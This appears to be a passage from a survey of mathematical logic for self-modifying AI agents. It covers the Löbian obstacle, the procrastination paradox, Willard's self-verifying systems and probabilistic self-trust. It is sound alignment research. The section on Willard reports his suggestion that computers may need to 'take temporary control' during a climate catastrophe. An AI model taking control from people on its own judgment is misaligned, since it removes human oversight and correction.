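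Later agents seem to face stricter criteria, but Weaver regards the criteria as effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", calls the system "admittedly nonstandard", and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. The criteria also break the box rule, because an extra box in front of an agent's condition is no longer harmless. He mentions that transfinite degrees of assertibility might accommodate the rule but does not develop the idea. A separate problem is whether such a chain of agents could postpone the goal forever.

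### The descending constants make everything assertible

Weaver assumes that some version of both assertible soundness and the safety theorem still holds after he adds the constants, but they can't both hold while the generalisation axiom is in force.

1. For every number n, the enlarged theory can prove κ₁ > n, using the first n + 1 axioms about the constants. The theory can prove this fact about itself.
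2. By assertible soundness, "κ₁ > n" is assertible for every n.
3. By the generalisation axiom, "κ₁ is greater than every number" is assertible.
4. But κ₁ is a number, so it isn't greater than itself. The theory proves this, so by capture the negation of the sentence in line 3 is also assertible.
5. So □(0 = 1).

Every sentence is then assertible, including □^κ₂ G. The theory therefore proves □^κ₁ G outright, and M₁ may take any action, such as opening all the floodgates. The enlarged theory is still consistent, so this failure does not show up as a contradiction.

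The safety theorem doesn't apply because its proof requires axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers, and no ordinary numbers satisfy all of these axioms. The enlarged theory is *ω-inconsistent* because it proves that some number equals κ₁, but also proves for each particular number that that number is not κ₁. The theory can then use the generalisation axiom to derive □(0 = 1).

We could block line 3 by dropping the direction of the axiom that goes from the instances to the universal sentence. But Weaver's proof of assertible consistency and his treatment of reflectively coherent trust both depend on that direction. Adopting axioms for only finitely many constants would also avoid the problem, and would bring back a chain that ends.

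Weaver told Muehlhauser that "something essential is missing" from the description of the problem. Of the existing approaches, he preferred Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", in which each agent's trust depends on an unspecified number that goes down by one with each generation.

### Truth, meaning and the continued refusal of release

Weaver returned to the subject in *Truth and meaningfulness* (July 2025), which covers truth as well as assertibility. He accepts "'φ' is true if and only if φ" for meaningful sentences and counts meaningless ones as not true. If the liar sentence were meaningless, it would not be true, which is what it states, so it would be meaningful after all. If it is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver concludes that the liar sentence is not meaningless, but he does not conclude that it is meaningful.

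He accepts capture for meaningful sentences but rejects release, even for 0 = 1. He writes that a compelling proof that 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but "'outrageous' does not entail 'false'". Mathematicians keep adopting stronger axioms, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that these will always be consistent. He accepts a rule of release only in special settings.

In October 2025, Weaver proved in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* that a small system with all three notions is consistent. For each of its theorems, the system also proves that the theorem is assertible, true and meaningful. It has no quantifiers or arithmetic, so a parent could not use it to describe a successor's possible proofs. Like S□, it proves ¬¬□(0 = 1), which Weaver takes to mean that we can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

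A truth predicate of this kind wouldn't give the parent at the dam more than assertibility does. "The water never rises above the wall" is meaningful, so it is equivalent to the claim that it is true. The parent would therefore need release to infer that the sentence is true from the fact that it is assertible.

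## Weak arithmetic that proves its own consistency

The computer scientist Dan Willard weakens arithmetic but keeps truth and classical logic, whereas Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and replaces truth with assertibility. Willard introduced his approach in *Self-verifying axiom systems* (1993). His systems prove their own consistency, and some also prove release for a limited class of sentences, which is enough to license a successor for some goals.

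### Arithmetic without guaranteed results

Peano arithmetic proves that addition and multiplication are *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a sum and a product. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard 2001) uses a language with no symbol for either operation. Its operations, which include subtraction, division, logarithms and roots, never give a result larger than their largest input. "x + y = z" becomes "z − x = y", and "x × y = z" becomes a statement about dividing z by x. The theory can prove that 12 is the product of 3 and 4, but it can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

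The theories are strong in other respects. Their designers start from a base theory A, such as Peano arithmetic, and the new theory proves a translation of every Π1 theorem of A. For example, it proves that any product of x and y is also a product of y and x.

The theory also has an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. Such an axiom is easy to write for any theory whose axioms a computer can list, but it usually makes the theory inconsistent. Finding an arithmetic that stays consistent when the axiom is added is harder.

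Willard notes that the second incompleteness theorem still applies to any theory that proves Peano arithmetic's Π1 theorems and satisfies the derivability conditions, so his systems must violate at least one condition. Necessitation holds, because the theory can check any actual proof. But distribution and iteration both require a larger proof to exist whenever certain smaller ones do. For instance, joining two proofs end to end gives a proof whose code is about the product of their codes, and the theory can't prove that this product exists.

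### What each system proves about itself

The systems differ in which proofs their consistency axiom covers. A *Hilbert-style* proof is a list of lines, and it can use detachment. A *tableau* proof of φ starts from "not φ" and breaks this sentence and the axioms into their parts, branching at each "or", until every branch contains a sentence and its negation. Tableau proofs are cut-free, so they can't use detachment or lemmas.

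The first three systems in the table come from the 2001 paper. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes the fourth, which allows some lemmas. A Σ1 sentence is a claim that at least one number passes some computable check.

| System | Operations it proves total | Proofs covered | What it proves about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS(A) | adding one, addition | tableau | none proves 0 = 1 |
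| ISλ(A) | adding one, addition | tableau | none proves 0 = 1, and some release |
| ISREF(A) | not even adding one | Hilbert-style | none proves 0 = 1, and some release |
| IS-Tab-1(A) | adding one, addition | tableau, with Π1 and Σ1 lemmas | no Π1 sentence is both proved and refuted |

The consistency proof for IS(A) shows why addition is harmless and multiplication is not.

1. Suppose IS(A) is inconsistent, and let y be the smallest code of a tableau proof of 0 = 1.
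2. The proof can introduce larger numbers only by adding numbers it already has, which at most doubles the largest one. It has too few steps to reach y this way, so it mentions only numbers below y.
3. The consistency axiom is true of all numbers below y, because none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1. The other axioms are true too.
4. So at least one branch contains only sentences that are true when restricted to numbers below y. That branch can't contain a contradiction, so y does not code a proof after all.

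Step 2 fails with multiplication. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, but squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits, so a short proof can contain terms for numbers larger than its own code.

The advantages of the different systems can't be combined. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that a theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs if it proves that every number has a successor. Willard showed that such a theory can't prove its own consistency for tableau proofs if it proves that multiplication is total.

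If A's Π1 theorems are true, then all the axioms of these systems are also true. An agent that reasons in one of them therefore meets the outer requirement.

### How much release the systems prove

The earlier argument from consistency to release for Π1 sentences has two premises. IS-Tab-1 proves the first, which is the kind of consistency the argument needs. But Willard shows that no consistent theory that proves all of Peano arithmetic's Π1 theorems can prove release for every Π1 sentence, even if it proves no operation total. So for some Π1 sentences, IS-Tab-1 can't prove the second premise, that it refutes the sentence if the sentence is false.

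According to Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, a theory with this kind of consistency instead infers a translation of φ from the existence of a proof of φ. The translation states that the theory's base axioms do not refute φ. It is true exactly when φ is, but the theory can't prove that they are equivalent. A parent at the dam would learn that the base axioms don't refute "if b, then G", which is not enough to conclude G.

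ISλ and ISREF prove a principle that Willard calls *tangibility reflection*, which is closer to release. Under this principle, if φ has a proof and x is a "tangible" number, then φ holds when its unbounded "for all" quantifiers cover only the numbers up to x. In ISREF, x is tangible if some number exceeds it by at least 2. In ISλ, x is tangible if some number exceeds xᵏ, for a fixed k that depends on λ (k = 5 is enough when λ is ¾). All ordinary numbers are tangible, but neither theory can prove this.

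ISREF also proves that if y codes a proof of φ, then φ holds for numbers up to y − 1. No consistent theory of this kind can prove the same for numbers up to y. Gödel's sentence, "no number codes a proof of this sentence", illustrates the limit. If y were the code of its first proof, the sentence would hold for every number below y and fail at y.

The restriction affects only unbounded "for all" quantifiers, so ISλ and ISREF prove ordinary release for Σ1 sentences and for sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded. Peano arithmetic cannot do this, by Löb's theorem.

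### Licensing a successor for a fixed period

Suppose the goal is to keep the water below the wall for the next million minutes, or about two years. A record with ten bits for each minute has ten million bits, so its code is less than 2^10,000,000. The goal then becomes the bounded claim that every accurate record coded by a number below this limit shows the water below the wall. ISREF has a constant for every number, including this limit, although writing out the constant for this limit takes over a megabyte.

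A parent that reasons in ISREF can now complete the central steps of the licensing inference, because it has release for b → G as long as b is also a bounded claim. To cover all actions at once, the parent needs release for formulas with variables. Willard states that versions of ISREF and ISλ with this form of release are also consistent, but omits the proofs.

Unlike the same argument in a logic without contraction, this one does not make every action provably safe. The theory's axioms are true, so the theory can't prove that opening all the floodgates is safe unless it is. A successor with the same theory and goal can also use the argument to justify its own successor.

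Suppose the parent must ensure that "the water never rises above the wall", with no time limit. Tangibility reflection lets it conclude that this holds only up to each tangible number. The parent could instead build a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. The parent itself would use a system built from Peano arithmetic that has the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" for each Π1 sentence φ. These axioms let the parent license the successor for any finite list of actions, but the successor faces the Löbian obstacle if it tries to build another agent like itself.

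### The cost of proofs without lemmas

Unlike ISREF, ISλ can prove that every minute has a next minute, but it certifies only tableau proofs. A successor with tableau proofs of φ and of φ → ψ can't act on ψ just by applying detachment, because the parent's release principle doesn't cover the result. Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem guarantees that ψ has a tableau proof, but the successor still has to find it. Willard warns that this proof may be "more than exponentially" longer than the proofs it replaces.

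A toy theory of the dam shows how fast proof length can grow. Its axioms are the usual laws of addition, multiplication and powers, plus two about the dam. The first says that the dam is safe at minute 0, and the second that if it is safe at one minute, it is safe at the next. A proof without lemmas that the dam is safe at minute N must use the second dam axiom N times, once for each earlier minute.

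Lemmas can make the proof much shorter. Let Q(y) be the claim that if the dam is safe at any minute, it is also safe y minutes later. Applying Q(y) twice gives Q(2y), so five doublings lead from Q(1) to Q(32). A second layer of lemmas can speed up the doubling. Let R(z) be the claim that, for every y, Q(y) implies Q(2ᶻ × y). Applying R(z) twice gives R(2z), so five doublings lead from R(1) to R(32), which together with Q(1) gives Q(2³²). A third layer speeds up the doubling of z in the same way.

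| Layers of lemmas | Minute reached after five doublings in the top layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 3 | 2^(2³²), a number with over a billion digits |

The right-hand column also gives the number of times a proof without lemmas must use the second axiom. Each further layer adds another exponential, so no fixed number of exponentials bounds the growth.

IS-Tab-1 recovers part of the loss by allowing Π1 lemmas like Q(32), though it does not allow more complex lemmas like R(32).

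### Excluded middle as a way back to detachment

Willard's logic is classical, so a tableau can prove "φ or not φ" for any φ. Adding these theorems as axioms normally only shortens proofs. But Willard shows that adding them makes his system inconsistent if its self-consistency axiom also covers the shorter proofs.

The new axioms let a tableau imitate detachment. Given proofs of φ and φ → ψ, a tableau proof of ψ starts with "not ψ" and adds the axiom "φ or not φ", which splits the tableau into two branches. The proof of φ → ψ closes the branch with φ, and the proof of φ closes the branch with "not φ". The resulting proof is only slightly longer than the two original proofs together. The result of Pudlák and Solovay then applies, because the theory proves that every number has a successor.

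Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, reports that excluded middle is safe as an axiom for sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, but not for sentences with two alternating unbounded quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y". The question was open for Π1 and Σ1 sentences, and in 2020 Willard conjectured that the Π1 case is safe.

If designers speed up a successor's theorem prover and extend the consistency axiom to it, the theory may therefore become inconsistent and license every action. If they don't extend the axiom, the parent has no guarantee about what the faster prover finds. Compressed proofs raise the same problem. Willard considers counting a program's output as a proof when the program could print it within a given time. With that definition, even IS(A) becomes inconsistent unless it drops the totality of addition.

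### What the parent can't verify about a program

Suppose the successor's program estimates the lake's volume by multiplying its area by its depth. The parent can prove that any product the program returns has the right properties, but not that the program returns one for every input. Willard points out that for each fixed k, the theory can still prove that any two numbers below 2ᵏ have a product. A parent could therefore verify multiplication on a machine that accepts only 64-bit inputs, but not in a program that accepts inputs of any length.

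A program that checks every possible proof of up to n bits may have to examine about 2ⁿ candidates. To prove that the search finishes for every n, the parent would have to prove that 2ⁿ always exists. The theory can't prove this without also proving that multiplication is total, because any product is smaller than some power of 2, and the theory can find it among the numbers below that power.

This limits Weaver's suggestion that the successor fall back on a slow brute-force search. In Willard's systems, the parent cannot prove that such a search ends unless the designers limit its length in advance.

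### Willard's case for use by computers

Willard argues that practical problems don't require short proofs that numbers like 2^(2^100) exist, but that any thinking being needs some appreciation of its own consistency to see why its reasoning is worth pursuing. He suspects that computers may have to take temporary control if global warming makes the Earth uninhabitable for a time, and that they would need logics like his. In 2020 he predicted that AI systems would work better if they were aware of their own consistency.

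Willard concedes that the tableau systems don't prove multiplication total, that their proofs are inefficient, and that they prove their own consistency only because it is an axiom. He grants that a one-line proof from such an axiom is closer to "instinctive faith" than to a justification. An inconsistent theory can contain the same axiom, so having it gives an agent no evidence that its reasoning is sound. The evidence is Willard's own consistency proof, which designers can rely on whether or not the agent's theory contains the axiom.

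The limited release in ISλ and ISREF is more useful to a proof-based agent than the consistency statement. Willard's point about large numbers is reasonable for a model of the river, where the designers can choose a high limit. It is less convincing for a parent agent that wants to approve a successor's program for inputs and proofs of every size.

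## Whether a chain of trusted successors ever reaches the goal

A successor can build its own successor, and an agent that keeps rewriting its program is a chain of such handovers. Each agent in the chain can satisfy its action criterion just by building the next one, so the goal may never be reached. The online post *a simple model of the loebstacle* summarizes the designers' difficulty: the strongest remedies for the Löbian obstacle lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead agents to put a task off indefinitely.

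### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice the next day with the same program. The agent reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way somebody presses it, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses. This is the *procrastination paradox*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out in a short note from a December 2013 workshop, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley.)

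The formal version treats the agent on day n as a separate agent, agent n, and gives all the agents the same theory T. Agent n looks for a proof that a later agent presses the button. If it finds one before the day ends, it does not press the button. Otherwise, it does. Let P(n) be "agent n presses" and F(n) be "agent n or a later agent presses". The box again means provability in T.

1. P(n) or not P(n), by **excluded middle**.
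2. If P(n), then F(n), by the definition of F.
3. If not P(n), then □F(n + 1), by the agents' design.
4. □F(n + 1) → F(n + 1), by **release**.
5. If not P(n), then F(n + 1). Suppose "not P(n)" and apply **detachment** to line 3 and then to line 4.
6. F(n), by **cases**. It follows from line 2 if agent n presses, and from line 5 if it doesn't.
7. Nothing depended on n, so T proves F(n) for every n.

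Every agent finds this proof and leaves the button alone. T has proved F(0), and F(0) is false.

Löb's theorem already implies that a classical theory with release proves everything. In the setting of Fallenstein and Soares, where an agent compares each action with a fallback, such a theory would even prove that the fallback is the worst of all possible policies. But the button argument shows the problem more plainly, because a designer might want a self-trusting agent to believe each of its lines.

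The same reasoning is correct when somebody outside T applies it to a sound T. Either agent 0 presses the button, or it has a proof that a later agent will, and that proof's conclusion is true because T is sound. The reasoning causes trouble only when T itself contains it. An agent that uses the standard set theory ZFC can't use release at line 4, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle can easily bring the paradox back.

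### Which logics stop the argument

In LP, line 5 fails if □F(n + 1) is a glut, but T may not need line 5. The agents press exactly when they find no proof, so if we ignore the time limit and let T describe the agents in arithmetic, P(n) can be the sentence ¬□F(n + 1). Release for F(n + 1) then amounts to "P(n), or F(n + 1)", and each alternative implies F(n). Reasoning by cases is valid in LP, so PA*, the LP arithmetic that proves release, proves F(n) for every n, and its agents never press the button. The cut-free logic ST has the same theorems as LP over the same models, so an agent that switches to ST also waits forever.

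| Logic | Where the argument stops | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| LP and ST | line 5, and only if T does not identify pressing with the absence of a proof | the parent needs steps like line 5 to license any successor |
| K3 | line 1, if "agent n presses" is a gap | T can't assert that agent n either pressed the button or didn't |
| Affine logic | line 6, which yields only "F(n) or F(n)" | T can't treat a press as an ordinary yes-or-no fact |
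| Weaver's S□ | line 4, which yields only that F(n + 1) is assertible | T proves that success is assertible, not that it will happen |

Affine logic can keep excluded middle, but reasoning from its two cases then gives two copies of the conclusion, and merging them requires contraction, which affine logic lacks. K3 and affine logic both avoid the paradox by not treating a button press as a definite event, though a camera pointed at the button would settle whether it was pressed. If the designers add an axiom that every agent definitely either presses the button or doesn't, so that T can reason by cases in the usual way, the paradox returns.

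Weaver's agents do better. Under his box rule, an agent may wait if it proves that F(n + 1) is assertible. If S is sound, then by his safety theorem such a proof exists only when F(n + 1) is true, so some agent presses the button.

Willard's ISREF is a more surprising case, because it *has* release for F(n + 1), a claim that at least one number passes a computable check. Its axioms are true, so its agents can't all wait on a false theorem. The argument fails at line 3, because proving that agent n either presses or finds a proof requires proving that the agent's search finishes, which ISREF can't do for every n. For a single agent, a proof could include a constant large enough to encode a record of the whole search. But writing out that constant takes about as many digits as the record, so the agents don't have time to find the proof.

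### Endless sequences of theories

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequences, no theory has to prove release for itself. Agent n reasons in a theory Tₙ that proves release for Tₙ₊₁. Each agent can then license the next, and the sequence never ends. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, remarks that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound.

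Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that a cleverer choice of theories would not help. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, the theories have only *nonstandard* models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. This can be proved with the button example by counting agent n as pressing the button exactly when Tₙ does not prove F(n + 1), with no time limit on the search for a proof.

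1. Tₙ can consider agent n + 1. Either that agent presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n + 2).
2. In the second case, F(n + 2) holds, by release for Tₙ₊₁. In both cases F(n + 1) holds.
3. So Tₙ proves F(n + 1), for every n, and no agent presses.
4. T₀ therefore proves F(1), which is false of the ordinary numbers.

T₀ can also check each later agent's proof, so it proves that agent 1 doesn't press, that agent 2 doesn't press, and so on. But it also proves that some agent presses, which makes it ω-inconsistent, like Weaver's theory with the descending constants. In any model of T₀, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary natural number.

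The proof assumes that a formula of arithmetic can describe the sequence. Such a formula exists for any list of theories that a computer can generate, so the assumption doesn't restrict a designer. *Vingean Reflection*, an online survey of open problems in this area, calls the original sequence "Marcello's Waterfall" and attributes its failure to its self-trust, since each agent leaves the job to a later self that it expects to succeed.

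### A chain made only of activations

Weaver's endless chain has the same weakness. His argument requires M₁ to prove that M₂ will take *some* action once active, and that action could be activating M₃.

Suppose that each agent can either press the button or activate the next agent. Its program first looks for a licence to activate its successor, and presses the button if it finds none by a deadline. Pressing is always licensed, because it achieves G and capture then adds as many boxes as the criterion requires. M₁ can infer from this design that M₂ will either press the button or activate M₃, so Weaver's argument licenses M₁ to activate M₂. The same argument, with every index raised by one, licenses M₂ to activate M₃, and so on. If the deadline leaves enough time to find these short proofs, every agent activates the next and nobody presses the button, so G is false even though every agent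 has obeyed its criterion.

The descending constants already make everything assertible in Weaver's system because of its generalisation axiom. But the argument for activation doesn't apply that axiom directly, so a repaired system that dropped the axiom and secured assertible soundness another way would still license this chain.

Weaver's finite chains don't have this problem, because an agent with no boxes left can't license another in this way and so has to press. Alternatively, the designers could require M₁ to prove that M₂ will do something other than activate an agent, but the chain would then end at M₂.

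### The same pattern in theories of truth

Logicians studying truth without contraction had already found ω-inconsistency. *Infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic* extends the three-valued logic of the earlier test to all values between 0 and 1, with the same rule for the conditional. Because it lacks contraction, the ordinary Curry sentence can't be used to prove everything. In 1992 Greg Restall showed, by reasoning about models, that arithmetic in this logic with an unrestricted truth predicate is ω-inconsistent.

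A strengthened Curry sentence shows why. Let A(n) be the claim that n uses of the sentence λ lead to 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then A(1) is λ → ⊥, A(2) is λ → (λ → ⊥), and so on. Let λ be the claim that A(n) holds for some n. If λ has the value 0.9, each use of λ adds 0.1 to the value of A(n), so A(10) has the value 1, and λ must too. Any other value below 1 fails in the same way. But if λ has the value 1, every A(n) has the value 0, and so does λ. λ therefore can't have a consistent value as long as n is an ordinary natural number.

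In *Curry’s Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, Bacon (2013) replaced the reasoning about models with a proof inside the theory. For λ, such a proof goes as follows.

1. If λ, then for some n, A(n). This is what λ amounts to.
2. So for some n, if λ then A(n).
3. "If λ, then A(n)" is A(n + 1). So A holds of some number, which is λ, and the theory has proved λ.
4. With λ proved, A(1) would give 0 = 1 by one detachment, A(2) by two, and so on. The theory therefore refutes each A(n) in turn.

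The theory proves that some number has the property and refutes it for each particular number, just as T₀ does with the agents and the button. *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* isolates the principle behind step 2, the principle that moves "for some n" from inside a conditional to the front. Intuitionists reject it because the n that works may depend on how the antecedent comes to hold. Bacon identifies two natural subsystems of Łukasiewicz logic that each avoid the problem, but combining them brings it back. *Sorites, Curry and Suitable Models* offers another approach based on fuzzy logic that avoids the standard proofs of ω-inconsistency, though this does not prove that the resulting theory is ω-consistent.

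Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson studied classical Peano arithmetic with a truth predicate governed by Łukasiewicz logic. Their theory is consistent but has no standard model. This would do an agent limited harm, because any finite number of the axioms about truth can all hold of the ordinary numbers, and a proof uses only finitely many. Theorems about water levels would therefore still be true. But an agent whose goal mentions truth, such as the machine with the notice board, could prove that one of its notices will eventually have some property and also prove, for each individual notice, that it will not.

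ω-inconsistency does not always require strange numbers. ST with a truth predicate is ω-inconsistent even over a very weak arithmetic, yet one version of it has the ordinary numbers as its model. Its theorems need to hold only tolerantly, so "not every n has property A" can be a theorem with the value ½ alongside A(0), A(1), A(2) and all the rest.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a different way around the limits on self-reference, proposed by Paul Christiano. A system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore identify its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

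That small imprecision avoids the contradiction in probabilistic liar sentences such as "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". A system with exact access to its own probabilities would contradict itself whatever number it assigned. Christiano's system assigns almost exactly 30%, and gives about a 30% chance that the true figure is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. A fixed-point theorem shows that a consistent assignment of this kind exists for all sentences at once, but gives no way to compute it.

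Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as the proof-based systems. According to *Vingean Reflection*, it was also unknown whether the system overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective oracles*, which derive from Christiano's logic, make the failure easy to follow. They answer questions about the likely output of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* models the button problem by tracking, for each agent i, whether that agent presses and whether it or any later agent presses. If the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing, agent i must press. Otherwise pressing and not pressing look equally good, and it may do either.

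Suppose the oracle is less than certain that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Then it is also less than certain that an agent after i presses, so agent i must press, and the oracle should have been certain. A consistent oracle must therefore be certain at every stage that the button gets pressed. But given this certainty, no agent has to press. Every agent can wait without the oracle breaking any rule, because its certainty about agent i rests on its certainty about agent i + 1, and so on without end.

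### Deadlines and discounting

One reply is that the goal is at fault, since few real tasks are worth as much in a million years as today. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of pressing by 0.99. An agent that waits then values its position at 0.99 times the value of the next agent's position. No position is worth more than 1, so if nobody presses for a thousand days, the first agent's position is worth less than 0.00005. If nobody ever presses, it is worth nothing, whereas pressing today is worth 1. The agents can therefore no longer justify waiting forever by each being falsely certain that the goal will be reached. Fallenstein suggested proving a similar general result for reflective oracles, covering any goal where sufficiently late actions make little difference.

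Another objection in the discussion of reflective oracles is that discounting implies that, for some time t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts until t and then dies would be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who rejects this can't accept discounting as a complete solution.

A commenter there traced the paradox to a chain of reasoning with no base case, since each agent's confidence rests on the next agent's. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, the chain has a last member and the button gets pressed. Another participant found it hard to worry about infinite decision problems. The reply was that even in the infinite case, a person sees at once that the button gets pressed only if someone presses it, so a formal system that doesn't yield this conclusion has failed to capture how people reason.

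Even a true guarantee that some agent will eventually press the button is weak in practice. If the button orders a repair to the dam, a twenty-year delay may be as bad as never repairing it. A countdown only ensures that somebody presses the button by the last permitted day. The designers would do better to put the deadline into the goal, which also makes the goal easier for theories like Willard's to handle.

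### A classical sequence that stays sound

By the theorem about endless sequences, the theories can't all be true of the ordinary numbers if each proves the next one fully sound. Fallenstein, writing up joint work with Christiano, weakens this requirement so that each theory proves only that the next is *consistent*. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus a single axiom: if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

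If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that every Tₙ can do this, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. If it could prove this for all n, an argument like Löb's would make T₀ inconsistent.

The proof that T₀ *is* consistent uses the possible inconsistency of ZFC in an ingenious way.

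1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is then false, so Tₙ proves nothing beyond Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀.
3. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
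4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would be too. Every extra axiom is then true, and all the theories are sound.

The earlier argument showed that consistency is enough for release for Π1 sentences. Tₙ therefore licenses a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁ whenever G is a Π1 goal and a computer can determine whether the successor took a given action. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. "The water never rises above the wall" has the same form. These goals have to hold at every step, so an agent can't satisfy them by promising to attend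 to them later.

The button goal is not Π1, since it requires that somebody press the button on *some* day. The consistency of Tₙ₊₁ doesn't rule out a false theorem of that kind, so agent n can't use it to justify waiting for its successor. If agent n finds another proof that a later agent will press, then a later agent will press, because the theories are sound.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to discounted goals. They want a proof that a new action earns at least as much total reward as the fallback, but an infinite sum is awkward to check, so they compare finite parts. For any two times t and t′, the new action's reward up to t, plus the maximum possible reward after t, must be at least the fallback's reward up to t′. If the rewards and discounts are computable fractions, a computer can check each pair of times, so the comparison over all pairs is Π1. This lets the designers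 apply Fallenstein's sequence to an agent that balances gains over an unlimited future.

Each theory still proves slightly less than the one before, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But logicians usually measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that all of them share the ordinal of Peano arithmetic.

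*Vingean Reflection* says that a "Consistency Waterfall" avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the paradox, but is an unsatisfying model of self-trust. An agent that uses Tₙ can trust one that uses Tₙ₊₁, but not an exact copy of itself. With a strict safety rule, it may prefer to destroy itself rather than continue unchanged, because it can't prove that its unchanged self will be safe tomorrow. It avoids this by rewriting itself to use the next theory each time it examines its own code. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets an agent trust its own future self, though *Vingean Reflection* notes that this trust covers only some of the agent's goals.

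### What a nonclassical theory would have to match

In the discussion of *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents*, a commenter asked whether an agent that uses PA* is guaranteed to achieve G more reliably than one that uses BAD. BAD is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that BAD is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that BAD is inconsistent, so it permits every action.

PA*'s author argued that it does not prove everything. If so, its agent has to refuse some actions, which is an improvement on BAD. But the commenter wanted a guarantee, proved outside the theory, that for some class of goals, whatever PA* proves about achieving them is true. Fallenstein's theories have such a guarantee for every sentence of arithmetic if ZFC is consistent. Weaver's S□ has one for arithmetical goals, even those with boxes in front, if S is sound.

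No class of sentences defined by logical form is safe to trust when PA* proves them, because PA* proves a falsehood even about a single calculation, the one that checks its proof of G*. The button argument yields another false theorem, this time about an ordinary event. A proof in PA* that never uses release or the truth schema is also a proof in Peano arithmetic, so its conclusion is true. But an agent that accepted only those proofs would face the Löbian obstacle again, and it would have to reason in a weaker logic than the classical agent.

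### From proof to expected utility

Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks that results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking devices. He also considers maximising expected value a better picture of agency than acting on proof. He thinks it is better to prove that the whole system has certain properties, and that those properties tile, than to try to prove that every action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with *Payor's lemma*, which says that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence.

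In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how its program works, then rewriting itself can never beat adopting the behaviour that the rewrite would produce. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes one decision and never has to trust a later one.

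Their strongest theorem covers an agent that chooses each action separately and knows only the rule by which it will choose later, not the choices themselves. This is much closer to a parent that hasn't seen its successor's plans. The theorem requires further assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and can't force further modifications.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
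- The agent expects its later choice of the best action to be worth at least as much as the best action really is.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It partly fills the role that release had for the proof-based parent, by letting the agent rely on a decision it hasn't yet worked out. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest handling these with Christiano's framework, but note that it isn't computationally feasible.

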